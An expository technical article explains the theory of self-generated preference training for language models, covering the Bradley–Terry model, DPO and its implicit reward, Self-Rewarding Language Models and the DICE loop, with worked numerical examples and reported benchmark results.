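# What a Policy Learns from Preferences It Generates Itself, and Why Theory of It Is Scarce

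## The training loop and the questions a theory must answer

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. A person or a program marks one of two responses to the same prompt as better, and training raises the probability of that response relative to the other. In the original versions of the method, people supplied the comparisons. In some newer versions, called self-bootstrapped preference optimisation, the model writes the responses, ranks them itself and trains on that ranking, and the updated model then repeats the process. Benchmark scores often rise even though no new human judgement is added after the start. Several formal accounts now describe what the model learns, and all of them build on the same few definitions.

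### The penalised objective

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y. Seen as a rule of this kind, the model is a *policy*, written π(y|x). A *preference pair* consists of two responses to one prompt, with a label saying which is better. To turn such labels into a training signal one needs an assumption about where they come from, and the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a single number attached, its reward r(x,y), and the chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference:

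$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater is equally likely to prefer either of two responses with equal rewards. If the rewards differ by 1, the rater has a 73% chance of preferring the response with the higher reward, and if they differ by 2, the chance is 88%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by assuming a noisy rater who adds an independent random error to each reward and picks the larger total. The errors have to follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution. The formula cannot represent a crowd in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A.

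With a reward in hand, one could simply maximise it. The usual practice is to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy* π_ref, typically the model as it stood before this stage of training:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The penalty strength is β, so a larger β means a smaller step. Some formulas use the update strength η = 1/β instead because it makes them shorter. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The learned reward is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can put all its probability on one high-reward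 answer.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective can be rewritten in terms of π* as β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, exactly when π = π*, so π* is the solution.

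So the optimal policy is the reference policy reweighted by reward. Suppose that for the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" the reference policy gives Sydney 50%, Canberra 30% and Melbourne 20%. Let the reward be 1 for Canberra and 0 for the others, with β = 1. Canberra's weight becomes 0.3 × e ≈ 0.815, while the other two stay at 0.5 and 0.2. Dividing by the total of 1.515 gives Sydney 33%, Canberra 54% and Melbourne 13%. With β = 0.5, Canberra would get 76%. The ratio of Sydney to Melbourne stays at 5 to 2 in both cases because they have the same reward. Adding 10 to every reward would change nothing, because dividing by Z(x) cancels the increase. A response that starts at probability zero stays there whatever its reward.

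### The loop

One round of iterated preference training goes like this:

1. Sample. Draw several responses to each prompt from the current policy (*on-policy sampling*, as opposed to using a fixed dataset).
2. Rank. Score the responses and keep a better one and a worse one as a preference pair.
3. Train. Fit a new policy to the pairs, usually with direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, which aims at the penalised optimum above without a separate reward model.
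4. Replace. The new policy becomes the current policy, and the next round starts from it.

In many versions, the current policy also becomes the reference policy for the next round, which makes the penalty much weaker than it looks. If the reward stayed fixed, each round would multiply each probability by exp(r/β) again, so T rounds at strength β would equal one round at β/T. In the example with β = 1, Canberra would go from 30% to 54%, then 76%, then 90%. The penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total. In a self-ranked loop, this equivalence no longer holds because the reward comes from the policy and so changes from round to round.

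### The founding example

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University, made the self-ranked loop well known. They argued that a reward model trained on human preferences and then frozen limits what the policy can learn. To let the judge improve along with the policy, they used one network for both, starting from Llama 2 70B, an open model of the time.

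The first of the paper's three iterations is supervised training, and the other two are preference training. The supervised data consisted of 3,200 instructions with human-written responses and 1,630 examples of how to judge a response. A model trained on the instruction data alone wrote the judgements, and the researchers kept those whose scores agreed with human rankings. In each preference iteration, the model wrote four responses to each new prompt. The same model then scored each response three times using a five-point rubric, and the researchers averaged the scores. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair unless they tied. This gave 3,964 pairs for the first round of DPO and 6,942 for the second.

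| | After supervised training | After one DPO round | After two DPO rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement of the model's own judging with human rankings, by pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average response length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts. The score doubled in two rounds, which was a striking result in early 2024, and the researchers also found improvement when they rated responses to 50 instructions in a blind comparison. But responses became more than twice as long, and Yuan and colleagues note that length correlates with estimated quality and may explain part of the gain. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two DPO rounds. The researchers concluded that the training mainly helps a model make better use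 of knowledge it already has, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) later described the existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics.

The loop was meant to improve the judge, but most of the judge's measured improvement came from human rankings. The model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs before it saw any judging examples, and on 78.7% after training on the human-filtered ones. The two self-ranked rounds added three more points. Without the judging examples, most scores converged on 4 out of 5, and so many pairs tied that only 541 and 429 remained for the two rounds. Those models still improved on the baseline but lagged far behind the models trained with judging examples. The wording of the rubric also mattered. With a different five-point prompt, the instruction-only model agreed with human rankings on 26.6% of pairs instead of 65.1%.

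The training also used information from other models. A separate fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts, and Anthropic's Claude 2 compared outputs during training to decide when to stop. This doesn't make the result less interesting, but the model was far from training on its own.

### What ranks the responses

We can tell little from the training loss about where a method gets its information. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, makes this point and sorts methods by the origin of the reward. We can sort preference loops the same way. A loop is *fully closed* if, once someone has chosen the starting model, the prompts and the training recipe, everything else comes from the model's own outputs and a random number generator.

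Many loops are open by design, with responses ranked by an outside source such as people, a fixed reward model, or a second language model acting as judge. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) includes one example among its baselines, a Snorkel checkpoint trained from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 through three rounds of iterated DPO. The policy generated the responses, and a separate preference model, PairRM, supplied the preference labels.

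Human demonstrations can take the place of a ranker. In SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), the human-written response to a prompt always counts as the winner and the policy's latest attempt as the loser. The demonstrations provide outside information in every round. They also limit how far the policy can improve, because once it writes as well as the humans did, the winner and loser labels no longer mark a real difference.

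Even when the model is its own judge, the loop is seldom fully closed, though in principle it could be. Yang and colleagues class Self-Rewarding Language Models and related methods as boundary cases because many of them keep a supervised start, human-written prompts or a human-designed judging format.

A policy trained with DPO also provides a score that needs no prompting, the *implicit reward*, which is β times the log-ratio of the trained policy to its reference policy. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) rank fresh responses by this score and train again on the best and worst. They also mix some of the original human pairs into each round, because the implicit reward is an imperfect proxy for human preference and relying on it alone risks losing what the model had learned. Replayed human data of this kind is an *outside anchor*,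 meaning information that the loop does not generate. Without it, the loop would be fully closed after the first, human-labelled round.

The simplest score is log π(y|x), the log-probability that the model itself gives the response. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) studies this choice with a score fixed by the starting model. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recomputes the score from the current policy in every round. Both loops are fully closed. Huang and colleagues call this reward "stylized", and it is very different from having a model read a rubric and write out a justification, but it allows the whole loop to be written in a line of algebra. Much of the theory of "self-rewarding" is therefore about a different reward from the one used in the founding experiment.

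### Why rising scores are puzzling

Information theory has a result called the data-processing inequality. Let T stand for the facts that decide which responses are good (correct answers, say, or what people prefer), and let θ₀ be the weights of the starting model. A round of closed training computes new weights θ₁ from θ₀ and some random numbers, without consulting T again. Then

$$I(T; \theta_1) \le I(T; \theta_0)$$

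where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The same holds for every later round. A closed loop can lose information about the task and can never gain any. Yet scores go up.

The inequality is consistent with benchmark gains because it limits what the weights contain, while a benchmark measures how often the outputs are good. In the Australian example, let the reward be the log-probability under the current policy, again with β = 1. The reweighting then squares each probability and rescales. Sydney goes from 50% to 66%, then 87%, then 98%, and Canberra falls below 2%. If we swap the starting numbers, so that Canberra has 50% and Sydney 30%, Canberra ends at 98%. On a test that samples one answer, accuracy would rise from 50% to 98% without any new fact about Australia entering the policy, because the starting policy already favoured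 Canberra.

Huang and colleagues describe this in terms of "hidden knowledge", an older idea from work on model distillation. In their view, self-improvement is a computational gain rather than a statistical one, because it makes knowledge already in the model easier to use. The most probable of three possible answers is easy to find, but when responses are hundreds of tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word), finding the most probable one is NP-hard in the worst case. This means that no known method does it efficiently for every model, although computing the probability of a given response is still easy. Training could therefore help without new information, but the Sydney version of the example shows that it is not guaranteed to.

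### Four questions and two kinds of analysis

A theory of such a loop must predict whether repeated training settles, where it settles, how fast, and whether the end point is better by a standard from outside the loop. These questions are easy to answer in the example. The policy settles on its *mode*, the single most probable response, and reaches 98% after three rounds. This end point is a *fixed point*, a policy that another round leaves unchanged. Whether it is an improvement depends entirely on whether the mode was Canberra or Sydney.

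The update rule alone determines whether, where and how fast a closed loop settles. It cannot determine whether the result is good, because it treats right and wrong answers the same way. Whether the result is good also depends on the starting model. For rewards based on a model's certainty, Yang and colleagues require that the model already put useful probability on good solutions and that its confidence correlate with correctness. A theorem may also define success without requiring correct answers, so its definition needs checking. In their lower bound for a single round, Fu and colleagues count the new policy as a failure if it gives at most half its probability to its own top response, so a policy that gives the wrong answer "Sydney" 98% of the time counts as a success.

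The theorems also differ in how much they simplify real training. An *exact-update* analysis assumes that each round applies the reweighting formula perfectly, with unlimited data, perfect optimisation and a policy that can represent any distribution. The Australia calculations above are all of this kind. Such an analysis is useful for finding where a loop is heading, and if a loop goes wrong even under exact updates, more data will not fix it.

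A *finite-sample* analysis covers training in which each round uses a limited number of prompts and responses. This differs most from the exact formula when good responses are rare, because the formula multiplies a good response's probability whether or not it is sampled. With four samples per prompt, as in Yuan and colleagues' design, a response with a probability of 1% appears only about 4% of the time. Training cannot directly reward a response that was not sampled, so finite-sample results depend on *coverage*, the probability that the starting model already gives to the desired responses. Huang and colleagues therefore measure the resources training needs by counting sampled prompts, sampled responses and likelihood evaluations. Fu and colleagues bound the error by a quantity that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of response pairs per round, so halving the bound takes four times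 the data.

Even these results make some idealised assumptions. Fu and colleagues assume *realizability*, meaning that the network can represent the ideal policy. In both papers, each round also finds the best policy in the allowed class for its data, whereas an actual training run stops after a limited number of gradient steps.

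## The reward hidden inside a DPO-trained model

Solving the optimal policy's reweighting formula for the reward gives the implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy. This implicit reward equals the reward behind the preference labels under some conditions but differs greatly from it under others.

### From the penalised objective to the loss

Before DPO, the usual method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the preference pairs, and then train the policy to maximise that model's reward minus the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues merged the stages. Take the formula for the optimal policy, take logarithms of both sides and solve for r:

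$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward part is Z(x), a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a language model. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, this leaves

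$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Nobody knows π* either. DPO puts the trainable policy π_θ in its place and looks for the parameters θ that make the observed labels most probable. The loss is the negative log-probability of the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

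Everything in this loss is a probability that the two models can compute directly, so ordinary supervised training is enough.

### What the implicit reward can and cannot tell

The DPO loss replaces the reward with the implicit reward β log(π_θ/π_ref). In the Australian example with β = 1, the optimal policy raised Canberra from 30% to 54% and lowered Sydney from 50% to 33% and Melbourne from 20% to 13%. The implicit rewards are therefore 0.58 for Canberra and −0.42 for each of the others. The true rewards were 1, 0 and 0, so all three implicit rewards are too low by 0.42, which is log Z for this prompt. Because this offset is the same for every response, the differences between responses are exactly right.

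Preference labels depend only on differences between rewards, so they determine the implicit reward only up to a term that depends on the prompt.

This makes comparisons across prompts unreliable. If every response to a second prompt deserves a reward of 5, the optimal policy there equals the reference policy, so every response has an implicit reward of 0. "Canberra" then scores higher than all of them, even though its true reward is only 1.

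The average implicit reward of a policy's own responses is misleading too. The definition implies that it equals β KL(π_θ‖π_ref), which is 0.12 in the example and can never be negative. It measures how far the policy has moved from its reference, so it would also be positive if training had moved the policy towards Sydney.

### Four premises

Apart from the prompt term, the implicit reward equals the true reward if four things hold:

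- The Bradley–Terry model describes the labels.
- The labelled pairs cover every response.
- Training fully minimises the loss, on enough labels to show how often each response wins.
- The policy class is unrestricted, meaning that the network can represent any set of probabilities.

The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent circular preferences, but DPO still learns an implicit reward from them, and that reward depends on which comparisons the dataset contains. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. If the dataset contains the three comparisons equally often, the DPO loss is lowest when all three implicit rewards are equal, so the policy stays at its reference, as if people had no preferences. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and B, the loss is lowest when A's implicit reward is about 0.85 higher than B's.

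Coverage matters because the loss constrains only the responses in the pairs. If the pairs include Canberra and Sydney but not Melbourne, the loss fixes the ratio of Canberra to Sydney at about 1.63. The loss is equally low for a policy that gives Melbourne 20% and for one that gives Melbourne 90%, Canberra 6% and Sydney 4%. To determine the whole policy, the labels must link every response to every other through some chain of comparisons. Real datasets fall far short of this. Yuan and colleagues kept one pair per prompt, out of an enormous number of possible responses, so the score of every other response depends on how the network generalises.

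Full minimisation causes trouble of its own. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, point out that many public datasets hold two responses and a single label for each prompt. The preferred response then wins 100% of the time in the data. A Bradley–Terry model can match 100% only with an infinite reward gap, so the loss keeps falling as the ratio between the two responses grows, for every β. The minimiser does not depend on the reference policy at all, and the penalty has no effect. In practice the trained policy still resembles its reference, which Hu and colleagues attribute to constraints such as early stopping and weight decay. (A variant called IPO aims at a finite gap and avoids this particular failure.)

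DPO can recover a reward gap of 1 only if the better response wins about 73% of the comparisons in the data. A self-ranked loop rarely produces such data. If the model labels a pair by comparing two scores, it gives the same label every time. DPO can still learn the order of the two responses from these labels, but the size of the implicit reward then depends mostly on when training stopped.

### A policy that cannot express the reward

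A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so it can represent only some reward functions as implicit rewards. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) uses a very small example to show how much damage this limit can do, even with unlimited, honestly generated labels and perfect optimisation.

There is one prompt with three responses, whose true rewards are 1 for a₁, 2 for a₂ and 0 for a₃. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to

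$$\big(e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1\big)$$

The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response starts with probability one third. Relative to a₃, the implicit reward of a₁ is βθ and that of a₂ is −βθ, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. The true rewards of a₁ and a₂ are both higher than that of a₃, so no value of θ can represent them.

Now suppose that almost all the labels compare a₁ with a₃. DPO fits those labels by setting βθ = 1, which reproduces the true gap between a₁ and a₃. This also puts a₂, the best response, at −1. The learned order is a₁, a₃, a₂, while the true order is a₂, a₁, a₃. With β = 1 the numbers come out as follows:

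| | a₁ (reward 1) | a₂ (reward 2) | a₃ (reward 0) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| After DPO | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| Best penalised policy with the same single parameter | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.42 |

The last row shows what RLHF would find with an accurate reward model, because RLHF directly optimises expected reward over the available policies. Adjusting the single parameter could therefore have produced a large improvement, but DPO moved it in the opposite direction.

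The cause is the mix of comparisons. With equal numbers of all three kinds, DPO would raise a₂. It lowers a₂ once comparisons of a₁ with a₃ outnumber each of the other kinds by more than about 3.6 to 1. Gopalan and colleagues prove more generally that, with unlimited labels, DPO finds the expressible reward function closest to the true one, weighting each pair by how often it appears. These weights can change the outcome only if the true reward is not expressible. Good coverage does not prevent this, since the reference policy here gives each response a probability of one third. When a policy trains on responses it samples itself, its probabilities determine which pairs appear, and those probabilities change every round.

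We cannot tell from the example how large the error is in a real language model. Gopalan and colleagues give indirect evidence from AuxDPO, a repaired version of DPO that adds an adjustable number to each training response to absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. They trained Llama3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro itself, the gap was smaller, with 46.6% for DPO and 52.0% for AuxDPO. We would expect these results if inexpressible rewards harm DPO, though the added numbers might also help for some other reason.

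### Is DPO equivalent to RLHF?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation hides one more assumption. For a preference pair, let δ be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. It is positive when the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. The reweighting formula implies

$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

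If the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response, the reward gap may be too small to make δ positive. In that case, the optimum of the penalised objective still favours the rejected response. According to their theorem, DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if δ_{π*} is positive for every pair in the data.

The "if" half follows from the derivation above, but the "only if" half looks wrong. Suppose the reference model gives Canberra 30% and Sydney 50%, β = 1, and Canberra's reward is only 0.4 higher. The penalised optimum still favours Sydney, because 0.3 × e^0.4 is about 0.45, which is less than 0.5, so the condition fails. Under Bradley–Terry, about 60% of raters prefer Canberra. DPO trained on labels in that proportion reaches its lowest loss when the implicit rewards differ by exactly 0.4, which gives the same policy as RLHF.

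The proof reaches a different answer because its two halves assume different data. The "if" half assumes labels in Bradley–Terry proportions, while the "only if" half assumes the preferred response always wins. With labels of the second kind, a wider gap always lowers the DPO loss, whatever the sign of δ, which is the one-label problem Hu and colleagues describe. The argument for the "only if" half doesn't use the condition itself.

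DPO can indeed lower its loss on a pair while the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability, as the theorem highlights. This may be common. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs in a standard preference dataset violated the condition. The reward term in the formula averaged 0.20, while δ_ref had a standard deviation of about 47. Some of that spread probably comes from length, since every extra token lowers a response's log-probability. A model can therefore give a long, good answer a lower probability than a short, bad one, even if it is unlikely to write the bad one.

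They also deliberately damaged the reference policy by fine-tuning the model on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data before preference training. DPO then reached length-corrected win rates of 15–17% on AlpacaEval 2, while their own method, which adds a margin to the DPO loss, reached 24–28%. With an undamaged reference, DPO reached 25.1% and their method 26.6%, although a different GPT-4 version judged those runs. However one interprets the theorem, DPO seems to depend heavily on its starting point.

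### Implicit and explicit reward models

Since the labels cover so few responses, the quality of the implicit reward depends on how well it generalises. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compare it with the explicit reward model of RLHF. Both start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss. The explicit model computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's *hidden representation*, which encodes much of the meaning of the prompt and response. The implicit model uses the log-ratio of probabilities. Earlier studies had found that implicit models rank unseen responses less accurately, which is odd given how similar the two are.

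Razin and colleagues reject one suggested explanation, that an implicit reward model has a harder job because it must raise the probability of writing a correct answer to score it highly, and writing is often harder than checking. They prove that an implicit model can separate every correct response from every incorrect one by a margin m while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most e^(m/β). With m = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If correct responses start with a total probability of one in a trillion, they end at no more than about two in a hundred million, and the model will still almost never produce one.

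They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. A proposed route is easy to check, but finding one is believed to be hard. Pythia-1B, a small model, was trained as an implicit reward model and distinguished valid from invalid routes on unseen networks with 99.3% accuracy, but it generated no valid routes. The explicit version's accuracy was 98.0%.

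The explanation they support instead concerns individual tokens. Freeze the hidden representations, so that training changes only the final layer. One training step on an explicit reward model then changes the reward of any other response ȳ to a prompt x̄ by

$$\Delta r(\bar{x},\bar{y}) = \alpha\, g\, \big\langle h_{\bar{x},\bar{y}},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \big\rangle$$

where h is the hidden representation, α is the learning rate, g is a positive weight and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two lists of numbers point the same way. A response whose representation resembles that of the preferred response gains reward, even if it shares no words with it.

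The implicit model behaves differently, as the case of single-token responses shows. The final layer has a separate row of weights for each token. When DPO subtracts one log-probability from the other, the normalising terms cancel, so each training step changes only the rows of the two labelled tokens. Any two tokens that never appear in the training pairs therefore keep equal rewards, and the model's accuracy in ranking them stays at 50%, which is chance, however long it trains and however informative the representations are. An explicit model can rank the same tokens correctly if the representations separate good from bad.

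In longer responses, training on the preferred response can even lower the reward of a paraphrase. Where the two responses use different but plausible words in similar contexts, those words compete for probability, so raising the probability of one can lower that of the other.

Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four agreeing responses as the preferred ones and four disagreeing responses as the rejected ones, then trained both kinds of reward model from four small language models. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%. Chance would be 50%, so the implicit models ranked the paraphrases almost exactly backwards.

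A more realistic test used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained all the network's weights. The researchers trained on either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematics solutions, and measured how often the reward model ranked a pair correctly:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same kind as training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
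| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same kind as training | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The token explanation predicts most of this table, but not the ten-point advantage that implicit models have when trained on chat data and tested on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave that advantage unexplained, but they did rule out two other explanations for the implicit model's weaker results elsewhere, namely that it scores intermediate tokens and that its formula includes the reference policy.

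The first row is probably the most relevant to a loop that ranks fresh responses by implicit reward. Its accuracy of 64.6% means that the implicit reward misranks more than a third of the pairs, even on familiar kinds of prompts. Explicit reward models also make errors, but they are less likely to fail on a paraphrase.

### What one gradient step does to the two responses

The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall in several ways. Both probabilities may rise, or both may fall. The direction of a training step is

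$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(\delta_\theta - \delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

for one pair. The bracket pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down. The factor σ(·) is a weight that starts at one half, when the policy equals its reference, and shrinks as the gap widens. With β = 0.1 and a pair that starts at δ = −47, it drops below 1% before the two responses become equally probable.

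If every response had its own independent parameter, a step would always raise the preferred response and lower the rejected one. In a network, responses share parameters, and the preferred response can lose probability. Take three responses with probabilities proportional to

$$\big(e^{\theta},\; 1,\; e^{3\theta}\big)$$

and a label saying that the first is better than the second. At θ = 0 each has 33%. Widening the gap means raising θ, and at θ = 1 the first response has 11%, the second 4% and the third 84%. With β = 1, the loss on the pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31. Both labelled responses lost probability, and a third response that nobody rated took nearly all of it.

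This is *likelihood displacement*, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues analysed in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). Whether it does harm depends on the third response, which could be a better wording of the preferred answer or something much worse, and the loss does not show which. The earlier example from Gopalan and colleagues is more extreme, because the probability of the best response falls while that of a worse one rises.

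A related problem arises because models write one token at a time. After the two responses diverge, each position in the rejected response has its own context and next-token probabilities, and there the training step only lowers the rejected token's probability. Lowering one token's log-probability in a softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities) raises the scores of all the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable of them gains the most.

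Suppose the next-token probabilities at some point in the rejected response are 60%, 39% and 1%, and the rejected token is the one with 1%. After three unit-sized steps, the probabilities are about 80%, 20% and almost zero. The rejected token had little probability to lose, so most of the probability that moved came from the 39% token, which no label had marked as bad, and went to the most likely token. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) calls this the *squeezing effect*. The effect is strongest when the rejected response was already unlikely, which is common when the pairs come from a fixed dataset that other models or people wrote.

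On-policy sampling changes this, because pushing down a rejected response now removes probability from something the model would have written. If the rejected token in the same example is the one with 60%, one unit-sized step lowers it to 41% and raises the 39% alternative to 58%. More generally, the gradient of log π(y|x) averages to zero over responses drawn from the current policy. The frequent pushes against likely tokens balance the rare pushes against unlikely ones, so pushing down a random sample of the model's own responses does not, on average, sharpen the policy. Rejected responses from other sources lack this balance. This may partly explain why, as Hu and colleagues note, several studies have found that training on fresh samples often works better than training on a fixed dataset.

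The balance is exact only for the first step of a round. After that, the policy changes while the pairs stay the same, so rejected responses that were once likely become unlikely, and lowering their probability further starts to raise the probability of the policy's favourite response. The balance also depends on the rejected responses being a random sample of what the policy writes. A ranking that tends to reject the less probable responses brings the squeeze back even when the samples are fresh, and ranking by the model's own log-probability always rejects the less probable response.

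## Training again on the implicit reward

Chen and colleagues' loop, DICE (self-alignment with DPO ImpliCit rEwards), ranks fresh responses by the implicit reward. It is simple enough that we can work out what it would do under exact updates, but this explains surprisingly little of what happened in the experiments.

### How DICE works

Let π₀ be the DPO-trained policy that enters the loop and π₋₁ the reference policy from that first DPO training. Round t then has five steps:

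1. Draw 16 responses to each prompt from π_{t−1}.
2. Score each response by the log-ratio of the last two policies, minus a penalty for length:

$$r_t(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y \mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

3. Keep the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a preference pair.
4. Mix in pairs from the original preference dataset, so that they make up a fraction γ of the training data.
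5. Run DPO with π_{t−1} as both starting point and reference. The result is π_t.

Here |y| is the length of the response in characters. Without the penalty, the winners in the first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. Chen and colleagues chose the α that brought this average gap closest to zero. With α = 0.023, the gap was −21 characters. Finding α requires no training, only rescoring the same responses.

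Chen and colleagues started from two models, Zephyr-7B-beta and a DPO-trained Llama-3-8B. Both had been trained on UltraFeedback, which also supplied the replayed pairs. Chen and colleagues describe these pairs as human preference data, but Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, attribute the UltraFeedback labels to GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo also judges AlpacaEval 2.0, so the test and the replayed pairs, which serve as the outside anchor, probably reflect some of the same preferences.

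The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, which correct for the judge's bias toward long answers. Zephyr started at 12.69% and Llama at 18.20%.

| Method | Zephyr, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Llama, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 19.03% | 20.71% | 14.02% | 25.08% | 27.55% | 20.61% |
| Model prompted to judge its own responses | 15.36% | 14.14% | 13.95% | 20.30% | 21.80% | 16.86% |
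| More DPO on the original pairs, with a new reference each round | 13.40% | 4.58% | – | 22.29% | 22.50% | – |

Two rounds of DICE raised AlpacaEval scores by 8.02 points for Zephyr and 9.35 for Llama. In 2024 that put the 8-billion-parameter Llama model ahead of Google's Gemini Pro on the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues tuned β and γ on AlpacaEval, so their results on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, are more reliable evidence. A Mistral model judged answers to the benchmark's 500 technical problems, and scores rose from 10.2% to 18.5% for Zephyr and from 22.3% to 39.1% for Llama.

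The third round erased most of the AlpacaEval gain. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to the drop.

### Exact updates follow a straight line

Chen and colleagues leave a theory of the learned policy to future work, but part of it takes only a few lines. Drop the length penalty and the replayed pairs for now, and assume exact updates. Assume also that the labels are *soft*, meaning that the higher-scoring response wins with the Bradley–Terry probability instead of every time. DPO then recovers the score differences exactly, and the reweighting formula gives

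$$\pi_t \;\propto\; \pi_{t-1}\exp\!\left(\frac{r_t}{\beta}\right) \;=\; \pi_{t-1}\cdot\frac{\pi_{t-1}}{\pi_{t-2}} \;=\; \frac{\pi_{t-1}^2}{\pi_{t-2}}$$

In logarithms, this is

$$\log \pi_t - \log \pi_{t-1} = \log \pi_{t-1} - \log \pi_{t-2} + c(x)$$

where c(x) only keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Apart from that constant, each round changes every log-probability by the same amount as the round before. The log-probabilities therefore move along a straight line, whose direction the first DPO training set before the loop began. After t rounds,

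$$\pi_t \;\propto\; \pi_{-1}\left(\frac{\pi_0}{\pi_{-1}}\right)^{t+1}$$

If the first DPO training found the exact optimum for some reward r at penalty strength β, then π_t is the optimum for the same reward at β/(t+1). Two rounds of DICE would amount to dividing the original β by three.

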